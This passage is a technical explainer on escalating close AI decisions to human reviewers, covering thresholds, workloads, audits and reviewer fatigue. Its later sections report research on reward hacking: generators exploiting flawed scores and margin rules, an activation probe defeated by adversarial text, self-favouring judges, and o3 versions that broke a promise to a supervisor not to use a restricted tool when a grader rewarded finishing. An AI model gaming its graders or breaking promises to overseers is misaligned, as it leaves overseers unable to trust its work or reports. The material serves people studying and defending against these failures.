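Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to their usual level, but clinicians still missed more of the needed ones. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the message about a withheld prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. The screen also still showed the AI's predictions for the patient's other conditions, which may have drawn clinicians' attention to those conditions instead. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, but the two groups also differed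 in age and profession.

The safest way to ask a reviewer to choose between candidates is to present them all alike, in random order and without scores or ranks, with only a note that the system couldn't separate them. This loses little information, because a small lead in score is weak evidence that a candidate is better. If the lead is informative, code can combine it with the reviewer's choice afterwards.

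### How many candidates to show

A reviewer who sees only the top two candidates can miss a strong one, like P in the first example. In *Approval-Based Shortlisting*, Lackner and Maly (2022) study rules that use the scores to set the length of a shortlist. Their scores are votes for candidates such as award nominees, but the rules work for any ranking.

The Largest Gap rule cuts the list at the biggest drop between neighbouring scores. If five candidates score 0.72, 0.71, 0.70, 0.52 and 0.50, the reviewer sees the top three. Showing only two would leave out a candidate that trails the second by 0.01.

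This rule works badly when the scores have no clear drop. Suppose they are 0.70, 0.66, 0.63 and 0.60. The leader's margin of 0.04 is below a δ of 0.05, so the system should ask a person, but the largest gap comes right after the leader, so the shortlist contains only one candidate. Removing the candidate at 0.63 puts the largest gap between 0.66 and 0.60, and the shortlist grows to two. Lackner and Maly show that removing a losing candidate can change the result in this way.

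Another of their rules, First k-Gap, cuts the list at the first gap of at least k. With k equal to δ, it is a natural extension of the margin rule. If the leader is ahead by δ or more, it is alone on the list and the system picks it. Otherwise, the reviewer sees every candidate down to the first gap that large, or the whole pool if there isn't one. In the first example, R, Q and P score 0.560, 0.524 and 0.480. Both gaps are below 0.05, so the reviewer sees all three. Largest Gap would cut the list after Q and leave out P again.

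A series of small gaps can produce a long list. Eight candidates spaced 0.04 apart would all qualify, though the last is 0.28 behind the first. Lackner and Maly recommend a version with a maximum length, exceeded only to avoid separating exact ties. They tested their rules on simulated votes and data from the Hugo Awards for science fiction, not on people choosing among AI outputs. Near-duplicates still need merging first, because a copy can take up one of the limited places.

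The error in the scores can determine k. Lackner and Maly suggest choosing k so that two equally good candidates rarely score k or more apart. If each composite score has an error of 0.05, two equally good candidates would score 0.05 or more apart 48% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would require a k of about 0.12.

A longer list also takes longer to read. With errors of 0.05, letting a perfect reviewer consider P as well as R and Q adds only about 0.002 to the expected score, or $5 at the earlier exchange rate. That calculation assumes the weights are right, but a reviewer who sees P may decide that fit should count for more.

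## How the threshold sets the number of cases people see

A threshold can be right for each individual case and still send people more work than they can do. The escalation rate, the share of cases that go to a person, is the share of margins that fall below δ. A team can estimate it before turning the rule on by scoring old pools and counting their margins. Suppose 500 past pools of four candidates gave these results:

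| δ | Past margins below δ | Escalation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 10% |
| 0.02 | 100 | 20% |
| 0.05 | 220 | 44% |
| 0.10 | 365 | 73% |

The team can also choose δ based on the workload. If its reviewers can handle a fifth of all cases, δ has to be about 0.02. With 500 pools, the estimated rate of 44% could be off by about 4 percentage points either way. The estimated rates also stop being valid when the margins change, which can happen even if nobody changes δ.

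### Larger pools and narrower scores

Drawing more candidates makes small leads more common. The next table assumes that composite scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.10, and that δ is 0.05.

| Candidates | Average lead in standard deviations | Average lead | Escalation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.113 | 28% |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.073 | 44% |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.054 | 57% |
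| 20 | 0.46 | 0.046 | 64% |

Going from four candidates to ten raises the best score by 0.051 on average and the second-best by 0.070, so the gap between them narrows. A team that draws more candidates to get better outputs therefore gives its reviewers about 30% more cases. The team would have to lower δ to about 0.035 to keep the rate at 44% with ten candidates. Real pools also contain near-duplicates, which push the rate up further unless the system merges them.

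Compressed scores have a similar effect. If the standard deviation falls from 0.10 to 0.05, the escalation rate for four candidates rises from 44% to 73%. An improved generator can cause this too. When nearly all candidates are good, their scores bunch together near the top of the scale, so people see more cases just as their choices start to matter less. (An improvement that helps only some candidates can widen the gaps instead.)

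The share of cases sent to a person can also jump when many cases have almost the same score. Suppose the cut-off is 0.90 and 70% of answers score 0.901. If an update lowers those scores to 0.899, all of those answers go to a person. Recalibrating a score can create such clusters, because a correction that preserves the ranking sometimes has to give different scores the same value (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026, *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*).

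### What a stricter accuracy target costs

*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) measured how the review workload grows as a team demands more accuracy. Each answer from an AI agent got a confidence score, and people reviewed every answer below a threshold. Without review, 19% of the answers were wrong.

| Required accuracy of automatic answers | Escalation rate |
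|---|---|
| 90% | 14.5% |
| 95% | 37.9% |
| 97% | 61.8% |

At the 95% target, 43% of the answers in the review queue were wrong, so the score concentrated people's attention on errors, though 57% of reviews still went to correct answers.

With a worse score, people must review far more answers to meet the same target. At the 95% target, the best alternative that combined several signals would have sent 77.3% of answers to people, and a language model used as a judge would have sent 99.5%. These scores rate single answers, so the results are about thresholds in general and don't test a margin between candidates.

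Using fewer labelled cases to choose the threshold also leads to more reviews. In the JEV experiments, Li and colleagues chose the threshold with a cautious rule and sent uncertain cases to a stronger model. The median escalation rate was 32% with 96 labelled pairs and 13% with 384, and the loss exceeded the allowed limit less often with the larger set.

### A cut-off that sent 88% of cases to people

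In *RobustDefect-LLM*, Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya (2026) tested a rule with both a confidence cut-off and a margin. Their system sorts photographs of steel surfaces into six types of defect. An image classifier makes the decision, and a language model only writes the report. The system refers a case to a person when the classifier's highest probability is below 0.90 or the gap between its two highest probabilities is below 0.10.

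The classifier was right on 268 of 270 test images. The rule nevertheless sent 237 images to people, an escalation rate of 87.8%.

| Classifier's confidence | Images | Errors | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.60 | 14 | 2 | Person reviews |
| 0.60 to 0.90 | 223 | 0 | Person reviews |
| 0.90 or higher | 33 | 0 | System decides |

Both errors were among the 14 images with the lowest confidence, so a cut-off of 0.60 would have caught them with 14 reviews instead of 237. The classifier was also underconfident. Its average confidence in the middle group was about 80%, but it got every image in that group right.

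The margin test sent no additional images because the six probabilities add up to 1. If the highest is at least 0.90, the second can be at most 0.10, so the gap is at least 0.80. Even with a confidence cut-off of 0.60, the gap would be at least 0.20 for every accepted image. A margin test of 0.10 can send additional images only when the confidence cut-off is below 0.55. Composite scores don't have to add up to 1, so a margin rule and a minimum score can each catch cases the other misses.

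Two errors are too few to justify adopting the 0.60 threshold from this table. Even if only 30% of the classifier's errors had a confidence below 0.60, there would be a 9% chance that both observed errors did. All 33 automatic decisions were correct, but this is also weak evidence, because the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from 89.4% to 100%.

The counts also come from clean images. With mild blur, noise and changes in brightness, the classifier's accuracy fell to 87.8%, or about 33 errors in 270 images, and some of those errors could have had high confidence scores. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya fixed both thresholds before the test without optimising them, and recommend recalibrating them for each factory.

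### Queues near full capacity

A small increase in the escalation rate can cause a large increase in waiting. Suppose 100 cases arrive each hour, λ of them need review, and the reviewers can clear μ = 10. In the simplest queueing model, cases arrive at random, the team handles one at a time, and review times vary widely. The average time from escalation to decision is then 1/(μ − λ) hours.

| Escalation rate | Cases for review per hour | Average time to a decision |
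|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 12 minutes |
| 8% | 8 | 30 minutes |
| 9% | 9 | 1 hour |
| 9.5% | 9.5 | 2 hours |
| 10% or more | 10 or more | Grows without limit |

With pools of four candidates and a standard deviation of 0.10, increasing δ from 0.0079 to 0.0095 raises the share of cases sent to a person from 8% to 9.5%. The team can't reliably distinguish these rates using a sample of 500 past pools, so it has to leave some capacity unused. A δ of 0.05 would send 44 cases an hour, more than four times what the team can handle.

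Waiting also depends on how much review times vary. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula to people who check AI output:

average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average review time

Here ρ is the share of the reviewers' capacity in use, and c is the standard deviation of review times divided by their average. At a rate of 9.5%, ρ is 0.95 and the average review takes 6 minutes. In the simple model c is 1, so the wait is 19 × 1 × 6 = 114 minutes, and the review brings the total to two hours. If every review took exactly 6 minutes, the wait would be 57 minutes. If c were 2, because a few cases took very long, it would be 285 minutes.

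Bartolucci and Vivo also show that when a queue is long, reviewers who want to save time overall should check fewer outputs and spend less time on each. A threshold that sends people too many cases can therefore lower the quality of their reviews.

Lowering δ sends fewer cases to reviewers, but the team may have to repair some wrong choices later. If a review takes 6 minutes and repairing a wrong choice takes the same team an hour, accepting a case with a 10% chance of error takes as much of their time on average as reviewing it.

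Growth in volume eventually overtakes any one-time adjustment. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) shows this for institutions such as patent offices, where the workload is the number of submissions times the hours each one needs. If that workload grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by 2.6 years. Halving the escalation rate would delay it by the same amount.

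### A threshold that moves with the backlog

A fixed threshold doesn't adjust to how busy the reviewers are. Lykouris and Weng (2024) studied this problem for social platforms in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or 4 million posts a month per reviewer. A fixed threshold overfills the queue when many borderline posts arrive at once, and when few arrive it leaves reviewers idle although they could be catching mistakes on less doubtful posts. Lykouris and Weng's rule sends a post to a person only if the expected harm of leaving it to the AI is greater than the estimated harm of the delay, which rises with the number of similar posts already waiting.

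Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, derive such a threshold for a language model that answers questions with help from experts. For each question, the system accepts the model's answer or puts the question in a queue. When b questions are already waiting, the best policy is to ask an expert if the answer's chance of being right is below

1 − M(b) / c_e

c_e is the cost of a wrong answer. M(b) is the full cost of one more review, which includes the expert's time and the extra waiting it causes for later questions. As the backlog grows, M(b) rises and the threshold falls.

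In the experiments, the penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. One question arrived every round, and the experts could finish a review in 35% of rounds. Without a queue, the threshold would be 0.75, the same as under the rule of DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju. With the queue, it can't exceed 0.694, even when no questions are waiting. An answer with a 70% chance of being right would therefore go to an expert without the queue, but never with it.

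For a margin rule, the equivalent is to lower δ as the backlog grows. A team that does this has to accept that the same pair of candidates could go to a person when the backlog is small but not when it is large.

### Accepted cases hide their errors

Saketos and colleagues' system has to learn how often answers at each confidence level are right, and it gets this information only from the experts. When it accepts an answer, nobody finds out whether the answer was wrong.

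A system that estimates accuracy only from expert reviews can get stuck with a wrong estimate. Suppose answers at one confidence level are right 60% of the time, which is below the threshold, so an expert should see them. There is about an 8% chance that the first five answers reviewed are all correct. A system that uses the plain average would then estimate the accuracy at 100% and accept every later answer at that level without review, so the estimate would never be corrected.

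Saketos and colleagues address this problem with a pessimistic estimate, the lowest accuracy still plausible given the reviews so far. The estimate starts at zero, so the system keeps asking experts until the evidence supports accepting the model's answers. They tested this in simulations that assumed experts are always right and used real model answers to two sets of mathematics problems and to medical exam questions (MedMCQA). They measured confidence as the share of 20 generated answers that agreed.

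On the medical questions, agreement among a model's answers was a poor guide to whether they were right. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the two models were right only 79% and 68% of the time. A method that treated the agreement rate as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times the extra loss of the best pessimistic method, measured against a policy that knew the true accuracies from the start. On the mathematics problems, where agreement was more informative, the same method was competitive.

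Pessimism protects the system while it is learning, but the model relies on accuracy at each level staying the same. Once the system starts accepting answers at some level, a new generator or a different kind of task could make those answers worse without anyone noticing.

### Random audits

The straightforward solution is to send people a small random share of the cases the system would otherwise decide alone. If people check 1% of accepted cases and find two errors in a month, there were probably around 200 errors among all the cases accepted that month, although an estimate from two errors is very rough.

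The audit has to include cases with large margins. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) describes a check on data that a language model had extracted for clinical trials. Experts reviewed the 40 items with the lowest confidence and 24 others chosen at random, and they agreed with the model on 35 of the 40 and on all 24. The low-confidence items show little about the items the model was confident about, and the random sample is so small that the true error rate could still be as high as 12%, even though the experts found no errors in it.

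As a rule of thumb, if n audits find no errors, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Confirming a rate below 1% takes about 300 audits without an error. In the earlier example with 100 cases an hour and an escalation rate of 8%, reviewers who audited 1% of the accepted cases would need about 40 eight-hour days to reach 300. If these audits joined the same queue as the escalated cases, they would raise the average time to a decision from 30 minutes to about 56. But the system has already acted on the accepted cases, so reviewers can leave the audits for quiet periods.

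Lykouris and Weng choose cases for labelling more selectively. Their system keeps a separate queue for posts whose labels would be most informative for future decisions. Reviewers take posts from this queue first, but it holds only one post at a time, so learning can't use up all their capacity. This method needs fewer labels than random sampling, but it relies on the system's estimate of its own uncertainty. A random audit can find errors even where that estimate is low.

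A low overall error rate can hide a high one for an important type of case. *DelistBench* (2026) tested language models that search for information to complete a database of corporate events. One model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, accepted 72.7% of the test records automatically with an error rate of 3.7%. Most of the accepted records had no event to record. Among the few accepted records with a real event, 44% to 71% were wrong, depending on the model. A team should therefore audit a separate sample of each type of case that matters.

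Auditors also make mistakes. Suppose 2% of accepted choices are wrong, and auditors catch 90% of those but object to 5% of the correct ones. The audit will report an error rate of 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that a team can correct for this if it has estimated both kinds of auditor error from cases with a settled answer. If it hasn't, one label per case generally isn't enough to determine the system's accuracy.

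*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a process that deals with both problems. A reviewer labels each sampled conversation without seeing the AI judge's verdict. More experienced annotators then check a sample of the decisions, and a small group of experts can overrule them.

### A fixed number of reviews

A team can fix the number of daily reviews instead of fixing δ. Suppose its reviewers can handle 80 cases a day, and 60 cases have margins below 0.02 on Monday and 120 do on Tuesday. With δ at 0.02, the reviewers have time to spare on Monday and fall 40 cases behind on Tuesday. If the team fixes the number of reviews at 80 instead, they review the 80 cases with the smallest margins each day.

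The budget makes the workload predictable, but the effective threshold varies. On Tuesday, the system decides 40 cases it would have sent to a person under the fixed threshold. It also has to collect a batch of cases before it can rank them, or estimate a suitable δ from recent margins. A budget makes sense when the firm limit is reviewers' time, but a fixed threshold is better when the firm limit is the acceptable risk.

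A fixed budget also means choosing which cases to review first. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that the most suspicious answers aren't always the best choice, because a reviewer may be unable to fix them. They built a set of 720 answers, half of them wrong, from public data on finance and science. One method ranked answers by estimated risk of being wrong. Another multiplied that risk by how easily someone could correct the suspected type of error and by how serious it was.

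When people could review 20% of the answers, or 144, the two methods caught almost the same number of errors. The first left 60.5% of the 360 wrong answers unreviewed, and the second left 60.0%, the minimum possible with 144 reviews. But about 102 of the errors the second method chose could be corrected with the available evidence, compared with 43 for the first. The table shows the share of wrong answers that remained after these corrections.

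| Share of answers reviewed | Ranked by risk | Ranked by review value |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98.9% | 90.3% |
| 10% | 96.2% | 82.8% |
| 20% | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| 40% | 70.4% | 55.6% |

No people took part. Fixed rules determined which errors were correctable. A wrong number was correctable if the source contained the right one, but a claim that overstated its scope never was. In a breakdown of results at the 20% budget, the second method left every overstated claim unreviewed. It also left more harm in place when the researchers weighted errors by seriousness, because the worst errors were often the hardest to correct. A real reviewer could have withdrawn an answer with one of these errors, but this measure doesn't count withdrawals.

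If every candidate in the pool is wrong, a reviewer who can only choose among them can't help, however small the margin is. The review budget does more good on cases where the pool probably contains a good candidate that the score may have missed.

### Tired reviewers

The number of cases also affects how well people judge each one. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of radiologists whose correct recall rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammogram readings in a row. If a reviewer's accuracy q also fell from 0.78 to 0.66, and a mistake counted four times as much as a review, the threshold q − c_l/c_w would fall from 0.53 to 0.41. With two candidates, it would then be worth asking a reviewer about the closest calls when they are fresh, but not worth asking them about any case once they are tired.

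Zhang and colleagues' system, FALCON, uses the number of cases a person has already reviewed to decide whether to send another. The researchers trained and tested it with simulated reviewers, who improve briefly while warming up and then get worse. Their main measure is accuracy averaged over all possible escalation rates. On a set of everyday photographs, FALCON scored 74.0 out of 100, compared with 71.0 for the best method that ignores fatigue. On three other image datasets, its advantage was 0.9 to 1.5 points.

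FALCON's advantage depended on how quickly the reviewers tired. When the researchers trained each method for a specific pattern of fatigue, FALCON led by 0.8 points with reviewers who stayed accurate and by 5.0 points with reviewers whose accuracy fell from above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases. The simulation assumes that every case is equally tiring and that people don't recover during a session. Close calls between candidates may well tire people more than the average case does, so a count of cases could underestimate the effect of fatigue.

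A simpler precaution is to limit the number of cases each person gets. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that assigns possible bank fraud cases to a team of analysts within such limits. It estimates how likely each analyst is to be right about each case, then finds the assignment with the highest expected accuracy across the whole batch. The limits apply to each batch, such as a day's work, because a workload that is reasonable over a month can still be impossible on a particular day.

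In tests with nine simulated analysts, this method of assigning cases reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. In one of the six scenarios, it was not clearly better than random assignment. The tests show the benefit of assigning cases well under a limit, but they can't show where the limit should be because the simulated analysts didn't tire.

Alves and colleagues point out that assigning cases by skill may give the best analyst the hardest cases, making that analyst appear to perform worse than analysts with easier ones. They suggest periodically giving every analyst some randomly selected cases, which makes the comparison fair and provides new data as people's performance changes.

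## How generators can exploit the score

A candidate can win because it is good or because the score overrates it. Overrated candidates win more often than they should, even when the generator has no information about the score. Training makes the problem worse if it rewards the generator when its candidates are picked. A generator that supplies several candidates can also affect how the system scores the others and how large the winning margin looks.

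### Selection favours errors

The top score in a pool is partly luck. Smith and Winkler (2006) proved this for decision analysis in *The optimizer's curse* and showed that it holds even when the estimates have no overall bias.

Suppose a candidate's score is its true worth plus an error, and the two are independent and normal, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Among 16 candidates, the highest score averages 2.50. Half of that comes from true worth, by the formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), so the winner's true worth averages 1.25. The highest true worth among the 16 averages 1.77.

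With errors like these, drawing more candidates still helps on average.

### Why rare, very large errors do more harm

The outcome is different if the score occasionally has a huge error. Suppose half of the candidates are good, worth 1, and half are bad, worth 0. To score 5, a good candidate needs an error of 4 and a bad one needs an error of 5. The table shows the odds that a high-scoring candidate is good under three kinds of error. The last column gives the long-run result that Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) derived for each kind in *Whether or Where?*.

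| Error distribution | Odds at a score of 5 | Odds at a score of 50 | Winner's average worth as N grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90 to 1 | Over 10²¹ to 1 | Keeps improving |
| Laplace (larger errors are more common) | 2.7 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | Levels off |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom (huge errors are fairly common) | 2.2 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 | Eventually falls back to the average candidate's |

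Statisticians call the last kind heavy-tailed. Under such a distribution, an error of 50 is almost as likely as one of 49, so an extreme score contains almost no information about worth. A large pool is more likely to contain such a score, and best-of-N will pick it. That candidate will usually have a large margin, so the system will accept it without asking a person.

Normally distributed errors can cause the same harm if they are larger for bad candidates than for good ones. A judge might score ordinary answers consistently but strange ones erratically, so that the highest scores go to strange answers. In simulations of this case, Gui and colleagues found that best-of-N could do worse than random choice, even with a score that ranked candidates correctly about 83% of the time. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) found that the reward models it examined didn't have heavy-tailed scores, so it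 suggests that a link between error and worth also explains why quality fell in the 2022 scaling-law experiments.

Gui and colleagues also looked for the problem in 13 real reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the four highest-scoring responses were correct less often than the average response. All six involved writing code. One of these models did best with 2 candidates, and its accuracy was 5.9 percentage points lower with 32. Three others got worse as soon as there was more than one candidate, losing between 7.6 and 17.1 points.

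Ordinary tests of a scorer can easily miss this because a benchmark usually reports an average over the whole range of scores. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1% of the generator's outputs by score almost half the time.

### Inference-time reward hacking

A score can help at first and then do harm. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of a generator with three possible outputs. It produces a good one 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and a poor one 2% of the time, with true acceptabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The score ranks the good output above the mediocre one but ranks the poor output highest. The paper uses the example to discuss training, but the same numbers apply to best-of-N.

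| Candidates drawn | Chance that the poor output wins | Average acceptability of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.743 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.844 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.762 |
| 64 | 73% | 0.537 |
| 256 | 99% | 0.403 |

Four candidates give the best result, and with 19 or more, best-of-N does worse than a single draw. The average score keeps rising as candidates are added, so a team that watched only the score would wrongly conclude that results were steadily improving.

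In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) define inference-time reward hacking as this pattern of true quality falling while the score keeps rising. "Inference-time" means it happens while the model is in use, without any further training. They call the setting with the best true quality the hacking threshold. In the example, the threshold is four candidates.

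Their remedy, HedgeTune, finds that threshold from a sample of responses that have both an ordinary score and a trustworthy measure of quality. It converts each score into a percentile u between 0 and 1, and calculates the average true quality r(u) at each percentile. It then solves

∫₀¹ r(u) × (1 + n ln u) × uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

for n, the number of candidates. The left side is the rate at which the winner's true quality changes as n grows, so it reaches zero at the peak. The method assumes that the curve has only one peak. Gui and colleagues show that this holds if true quality rises and then falls just once as the score increases.

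HedgeTune can also tune a softer rule that picks each candidate with a probability proportional to e^(λ × score). If λ is 0, the choice is random, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-N. With λ = 20 and two candidates 0.05 apart, the rule picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. This limits the damage when that candidate is overrated, but the rule also rejects it 27% of the time when it deserves to win.

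Khalaf and colleagues tested the soft rule on 60,000 responses to one prompt. They made the score perfect except among the highest-scoring responses, where a higher score meant lower quality. Even when this affected only the top 5% of responses, the soft rule's choices had about 10% higher true quality than best-of-N's once there were around 50 candidates.

A more realistic test used 800 prompts, 12,600 responses to each, and scorers trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. When hacking occurred, adjusting n or λ avoided the decline in quality. Picking at random worked best in cases where higher scores went with lower quality throughout. Another reward model supplied the measure of "true quality", so the results don't show what people would have preferred.

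### Lowering the scores of unusual candidates

Another remedy is pessimism, which lowers a candidate's score when the scorer has little experience with candidates like it. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts poorly when an answer is unusual, so its error can serve as a warning. The adjusted score is

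score − λ × prediction error

They drew up to 512 answers per question from a 3-billion-parameter model. The table gives the accuracy of the selected answers. The first column uses the pool size N that worked best for the reward model, and the other columns use 512 candidates.

| Benchmark | Reward model, best N | Reward model | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
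| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. Drawing fewer candidates would have given most of the same benefit, although a team wouldn't know in advance how many to draw. On the two harder benchmarks, the reward model was so unreliable that ignoring it and picking the most typical answer worked better.

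In one example, the reward model ranked a long, step-by-step answer first out of 1,000, even though its arithmetic was wrong. The penalty moved it to 996th. That answer also ignored the required format, so part of the gain may come from favouring correctly formatted answers.

Pessimism often penalises the same unusual candidates that the composite score's diversity bonus rewards. This is another reason to remove the bonus when the system picks its final answer.

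### Generators trained on the score

If a team trains the generator on the winners, rather than only selecting from its output, the outputs that the score overrates become more common. In the three-output example, the poor output could rise from 2% of candidates to most of them, and would then usually win even in a small pool.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates the exact effects of training and selection for a small set of outputs and a flawed score. True quality starts at 0.31. Training raises it to 0.67 and then lowers it to 0.40 as the pressure to score well increases. Selection raises it to 0.68 and then lowers it towards 0.10. With a different flawed score that overrates an already common output, both methods reduce quality from the start.

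Training can also teach a model to act on its beliefs about what earns a reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray text suggested that a grader would reward even ones, and the model answered 4.

This tendency is hard to measure because a reward-seeking model behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. Højmark and colleagues therefore made the grader disagree with someone else:

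1. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and papers, which stated that graders reward one style of code and that the developer prefers the opposite style.
2. They trained a second copy on documents that reversed the two preferences.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each used the first style.

If the first copy uses that style more often than the second, the model is following the grader, and if less often, the developer. Both sets of documents mention both styles, so a difference is unlikely to come from the mere mention of a style.

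The researchers applied this method to several versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during one training run, before any safety training. Later versions followed the grader more. The method also worked for honesty. In one task, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish. Apollo Research's summary of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the rates.

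| Version | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version kept its promise more often than the earlier one when it predicted that honesty would be rewarded. It would therefore have looked like the better model in a test that rewarded honesty.

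To check the method, the researchers used a model that others had deliberately trained to exploit its graders. It shifted its coding style towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The o3 results come from unreleased versions in a single training run, so they don't show how strong the tendency is in released models. The graders also weren't composite scores, but if a team trains a generator on the composite score, that score becomes its grader and the same risk applies.

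### A probe that stopped working under attack

In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested one score on both ordinary candidates and candidates optimised against it. The score is an activation probe, which is computed from a model's internal activity instead of its text. It measures where the activity for a new text falls between the average for texts that follow a rule and the average for texts that break one.

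On 541 instruction-following tasks, where a program checked success, picking the response with the highest probe score raised the success rate by 5.2 percentage points over random choice. The gain disappeared when the researchers ran an automated search, with full access to the model's internals, for added text that would mislead the probe. They conclude that the probe is suitable for ranking candidates only when nobody is optimising the candidates against it.

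The attack covered only 20 prompts, and a generator in ordinary use has no such access to a scorer's internals. During training, however, it gets thousands of chances to learn what scores well.

Another problem was that the probe detected whether a text sounded like a violation, not whether it broke the rule. In a separate test of whether it could detect violations, it did equally well when the researchers deleted the rule or replaced it with one from an unrelated field. A language model did much better when it could reason step by step about a rule and a case together, but the researchers didn't test whether that judge would withstand an attack.

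### What each term can reward by mistake

A generator trained on the composite score can raise each term without giving the user anything better.

The fit term rewards apparent fit. If a judge scores long explanations higher, training encourages long explanations, whether or not they are right. If fit is the share of visible tests passed, training encourages code that passes those tests, even if it doesn't solve the wider problem.

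The diversity term rewards whatever differences its similarity measure detects, which might be in the names a patch edits or the words a piece of prose uses. At a weight of 0.2, superficial changes that raise a candidate's measured diversity from 0.2 to 0.6 add 0.08 to its score, which would turn a tie into a lead that the system accepts without review.

The cost term rewards a generator for moving costs to places where the score doesn't count them. Suppose patch A costs $4 a month to run and updates all the existing records. Patch B costs $1 a month but leaves the records for a person to update, which takes an hour at $80. If the score counts only running costs, on a scale from $0 to $5 with a weight of 0.2, B scores 0.12 higher than A on cost, even though the first month would cost $81 with B and $4 with A.

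Fit and diversity need better measurement, but the cost term mostly needs more complete accounting. After accepting a candidate, the team can record what people spend on it, including review and repairs, and add whatever the cost term left out.

### Influence over the pool and the margin

Some scores depend on the other candidates, so a generator that supplies several candidates can affect its rivals' scores as well as its own. An extra candidate can change the winner by widening the range used to scale the scores, and near-duplicates of a strong rival can lower that rival's diversity score.

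The margin rule also gives generators an incentive to move the lead across the review threshold, δ. Suppose two generators compete, and training rewards each one when the system uses its candidate. In close cases, a reviewer picks the leader 60% of the time. With δ at 0.05, increasing a lead from 0.04 to 0.06 raises the leader's chance of being used from 60% to 100%, while a further increase to 0.20 adds nothing. The leading generator therefore gains most from an apparent lead just large enough to avoid review. The trailing generator gains from narrowing the lead enough to trigger review, since reducing it from 0.06 to 0.04 raises its chance from zero to 40%.

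When one generator supplies the whole pool, one of its candidates wins in any case, so the incentive disappears. It returns if the team penalizes escalations during training, because the penalty rewards pools with one obvious leader, whether or not that leader is good. These effects follow from the rule's incentives, but none of the experiments described here trained a generator against a margin rule, so it is unclear how strong the effects would be.

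### Hidden checks and several scorers

A team can hide some checks from the generator, for example by reserving half of its tests for the final choice. Code tailored to the visible tests will then often fail the hidden ones. But hidden checks are no longer independent if their results reach the generator. Ramesh and Huang's revision step reported failed checks to the generator, which improved its programs but also revealed the checks. Training on the winners has a similar effect even if the generator never sees a test, because the hidden tests helped decide which candidates won. The team therefore has to replace hidden checks regularly or keep their results out of training.

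Using several scorers helps when a candidate that misleads one doesn't mislead the others. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested a panel of five judges from different model families. A majority vote was at least as accurate as the individual judges and less biased towards the judges' own outputs, but some bias remained. Judges with similar training can make the same mistakes, and a generator trained against the whole panel can learn to exploit them.

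Averaging the judges' scores also lets one judge's error raise the composite score. If one of five judges overrates a candidate by 0.5, the average rises by 0.1. At a fit weight of 0.6, that adds 0.06 to the composite score, enough to avoid review. The median would usually change much less.

### Separating the generator from the judge

There is good evidence that models judge their own work leniently. Pombal and colleagues asked 12 models whether programs had passed particular tests, then compared their answers with the real results. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when it had written the program itself as when an unrelated model had. Most other judges showed a smaller bias of the same kind. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), all eight models judging medical answers favoured their own, including models whose answers ranked among the weakest.

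However, a judge that ranks its own model highly isn't necessarily biased. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 ranked its own answers first among seven systems, and two outside judges also ranked them first. The paper could neither confirm nor rule out self-preference.

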